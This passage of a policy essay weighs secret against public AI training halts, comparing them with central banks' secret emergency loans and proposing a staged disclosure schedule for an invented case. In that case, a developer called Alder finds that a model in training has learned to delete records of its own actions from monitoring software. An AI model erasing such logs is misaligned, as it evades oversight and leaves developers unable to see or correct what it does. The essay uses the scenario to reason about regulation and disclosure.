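Secret halts could also be abused. An official could use one to punish a company for criticising the government, or to hold back a company while a favoured rival caught up. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fears that even an open slowdown would entrench the largest developers. If the slowdown were secret, smaller firms could not show that officials had treated them differently. An official might also quietly let a company off. In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A government with that attitude could press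 a regulator to lift an order before the public knew it existed.

Insiders could profit from a secret halt as well. An employee who knew that a company had stopped training its next model could sell shares in the company or its chip supplier to buyers who did not know.

Many halts would become public anyway. If a company withdraws a product, its users notice within minutes. A halt in training is easier to hide, but employees, data centre operators and suppliers may all notice. Suppose 500 people know about it, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a reporter in any month. The chance of a leak is then 39 percent in the first month and 95 percent within six months. A leak is also likely to be less accurate than an announcement, and may cause more alarm.

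Some halts work only if people know about them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about an international agreement. A secret halt could not do that. China might discover the halt, wonder why the Americans had hidden it, and trust them less.

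### Can rivals warn each other in private?

A company might warn its competitors without telling the public. This would limit the information hazard but could create an antitrust problem. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition, and an agreement to stop training new models might look like an agreement to limit what they sell. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

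On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The suit concerns public statements, so companies that publish a warning could still face such a claim. A private warning might look worse, because customers could not see what else the companies had discussed.

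Telling a rival about a fault is different from agreeing with that rival to slow down. A rival told to "check whether your models can alter this log, and install this repair" can carry on training. The difference is less clear if the sender also mentions that it has stopped training for six weeks, and the recipient then stops too. A court might have to decide whether both companies were responding to the same danger or to each other.

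A company could reduce this risk by sending the warning to a government agency, which would pass on only the fault and the repair. The company would not need to discuss its release dates, prices or plans with a competitor. Outside evaluators might also help. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes a plan by Amodei to give evaluators offices, access badges and laptops at the leading companies. An evaluator who worked at several of them could look for the same fault at each, if the confidentiality terms allowed it. But neither arrangement would protect an agreement to pause, which would probably need legislation or a clear statement from the antitrust authorities.

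### How far does the comparison with bank loans hold?

| | Emergency bank loan | AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Whom early disclosure may harm | The borrower and other banks | The company, and the public if the details help attackers |
| How people protect themselves | They withdraw money, which weakens the bank | They repair software, which also protects others |
| Who else needs a prompt warning | Usually nobody | Developers and users with the same fault |
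| Does the danger fade? | Usually, as borrowers repay and recover | Quickly after a repair, but perhaps never for a dangerous method |
| Main deterrent to acting | Publicity | Lost time, and perhaps publicity |

The theory behind secret lending applies particularly poorly to AI halts. In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, secrecy ends a crisis because depositors stop examining their banks. After an AI fault, other developers need to examine their systems, and secrecy would remove their reason to do so.

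Two years is also a long time in AI. Under the Fed's timetable for discount window loans, the public would have learned of OpenAI's September 2026 halt on 30 September 2028. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, several rivals would probably have a model as capable as the one that caused the halt long before the two years were over. From then on, the delay would mainly keep the public from learning why OpenAI had stopped.

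Less capable groups may be further behind. A criminal who cannot train a large model might still be unable to reproduce a dangerous method two years later, and a published description would help them do it. A two-year delay may therefore be too short for some of the technical details, even though it may be far too long for disclosing that a halt happened.

It is harder to tell whether companies would hide problems to avoid a halt. Just as stigma keeps banks away from the discount window, a company might keep training for fear of revealing a fault. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees accused OpenAI and Google DeepMind of concealing dangers (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). Both companies have since had reasons to become more open, but they still have an incentive to conceal problems.

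A delay would probably do less to change this incentive than it does for banks. In the earlier example of a $100 million loan, the risk of publicity outweighed everything the bank stood to save by borrowing. Suppose a six-week halt costs an AI company $300 million in lost progress and the publicity costs another $30 million. Even a delay that prevented all the publicity costs would cut the total cost by only 9 percent. Publicity would matter much more if news of the halt drove away the company's largest customers, but nobody has measured these costs.

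Halting could still gain a bad reputation, as borrowing at the discount window did. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". That was useful for the public to know, but it resembles the large banks' announcement in 2007 that they were borrowing without needing the money. If careful companies always add such a statement, people will suspect the worst of a company that cannot. Frequent halts might have the opposite effect, because outsiders will learn less about a company from any one halt if stopping becomes routine. OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again.

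### One invented halt, with four dates

A law on halts could set separate dates for disclosing the halt itself, the company's name, the legal reason and the technical detail. Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer called Alder tells a federal agency that a model in training has learned to delete records of its own actions from Alder's monitoring software. Two other developers use the same software. Suppose also that the agency has the hypothetical power to order emergency halts, and that it orders Alder to stop training the model until the company has fixed the problem.

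| What | Who learns first | When the public learns | Who may extend the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt is in force | Chairs and senior minority members of two congressional committees, 1 March | 4 March | The head of the agency, once, to 11 March |
| The company's name | The same legislators, 1 March | 31 March | A judge, to 30 May at the latest |
| The legal reason | Alder and the same legislators, 1 March | Summary on 31 March, full order on 28 August | A judge, for the full order only, to 26 November |
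| The technical detail | The software's maker and the two other developers, 2 March | 30 days after a repair is available, or 1 March 2028 if there is none | A panel of outside specialists, six months at a time |

In its notice of 4 March, the agency would announce that one developer had stopped training under an emergency order, and would tell the public whether they needed to do anything. Three days would give the agency time to confirm the facts. By then the software's maker would have told its customers about a temporary precaution, such as keeping a second copy of the records where the model cannot reach it.

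Alder's name would stay secret for a month so it could deal with the fault before its rivals and customers reacted. Alder could name itself sooner, and the agency could not legally silence it, because a company that thinks an order is unjust must be able to complain. The summary of the legal reason would appear with the name, so the public would not learn of an accusation without an explanation. Lawyers would have until the end of August to remove anything dangerous from the full order.

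The software's maker releases a fix on 20 March, so the technical details become public on 19 April. The agency lifts the halt on 26 April and announces this the same day. If the agency had followed the Fed's timetable for the discount window, all of this would have become public on 31 March 2029.

Different people control the extensions because they have different reasons to want one. The agency's head issued the order and may be embarrassed by it, so the head can delay the first notice by only a week. A judge is better placed to weigh a company's interests against the public's. The disagreement over predictions of bank runs in the Bloomberg and Fox News cases suggests that judges would be poor at deciding whether a training method was still dangerous, so specialists would make that decision. The specialists would have to disclose that they had granted an extension and how many times they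 had done so.

### Where the schedule could fail

Alder's name might come out within days. Suppose only five companies train models of this size. When the agency announces a halt, each has a 20 percent chance of being the company halted. The other four have good reason to reassure their customers that they are still training. Once two have done so, Alder's chance rises to 33 percent, and once all four have, everyone knows it is Alder. The agency could ask them to say nothing, but silencing four companies to protect a fifth would be hard to defend. It might be simpler to name the company on 4 March and keep the month's delay for cases where naming it would direct attackers to an unrepaired system.

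The private warning of 2 March goes to Alder's competitors, and it could leak too. Even if the agency removed Alder's name, engineers at the other two developers might guess it from the software involved. They would also learn of a rival's halt a month before the public could check whether they had taken advantage of it.

A repair can reveal a flaw before the technical details are due to be published. Attackers might work out the flaw from the 20 March repair within hours, while customers who had not installed it would have to wait until 19 April for a full explanation. In such cases the panel would need the power to bring publication forward as well as delay it.

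If the fault cannot be repaired, the panel could extend the secrecy every six months indefinitely. The Bank of England's secret loans of 2008 became public only when an auditor's deadline approached. Specialists on the panel who had already supported secrecy five times might also find it awkward to change their minds. Requiring new members to join the panel after two years would help. A fixed final date for disclosure would solve the problem for a bank loan, but after an AI halt it could force the publication of a method for making a weapon.

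A judge who hears only the agency's evidence may grant every extension it requests. Alder could dispute the agency's legal reason, but both might prefer to keep the company's name secret. The judge would then need to hear from someone with an interest in disclosure, such as a lawyer appointed to represent the public.

The disclosure schedule also starts only when a halt is ordered, so a company could avoid it by stopping quietly on its own or by not reporting the fault. A law could apply the same dates to voluntary halts above a certain length. That would cover Anthropic's month-long freeze of April 2026, but a company might then stop for 29 days instead of 31, or call a halt maintenance, to avoid disclosure.

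An American law would not bind a developer in another country. If a Chinese company had the same fault as Alder, the agency would have to decide whether to warn it on 2 March, when the warning would be most useful, or let it read the details on 19 April with everyone else.
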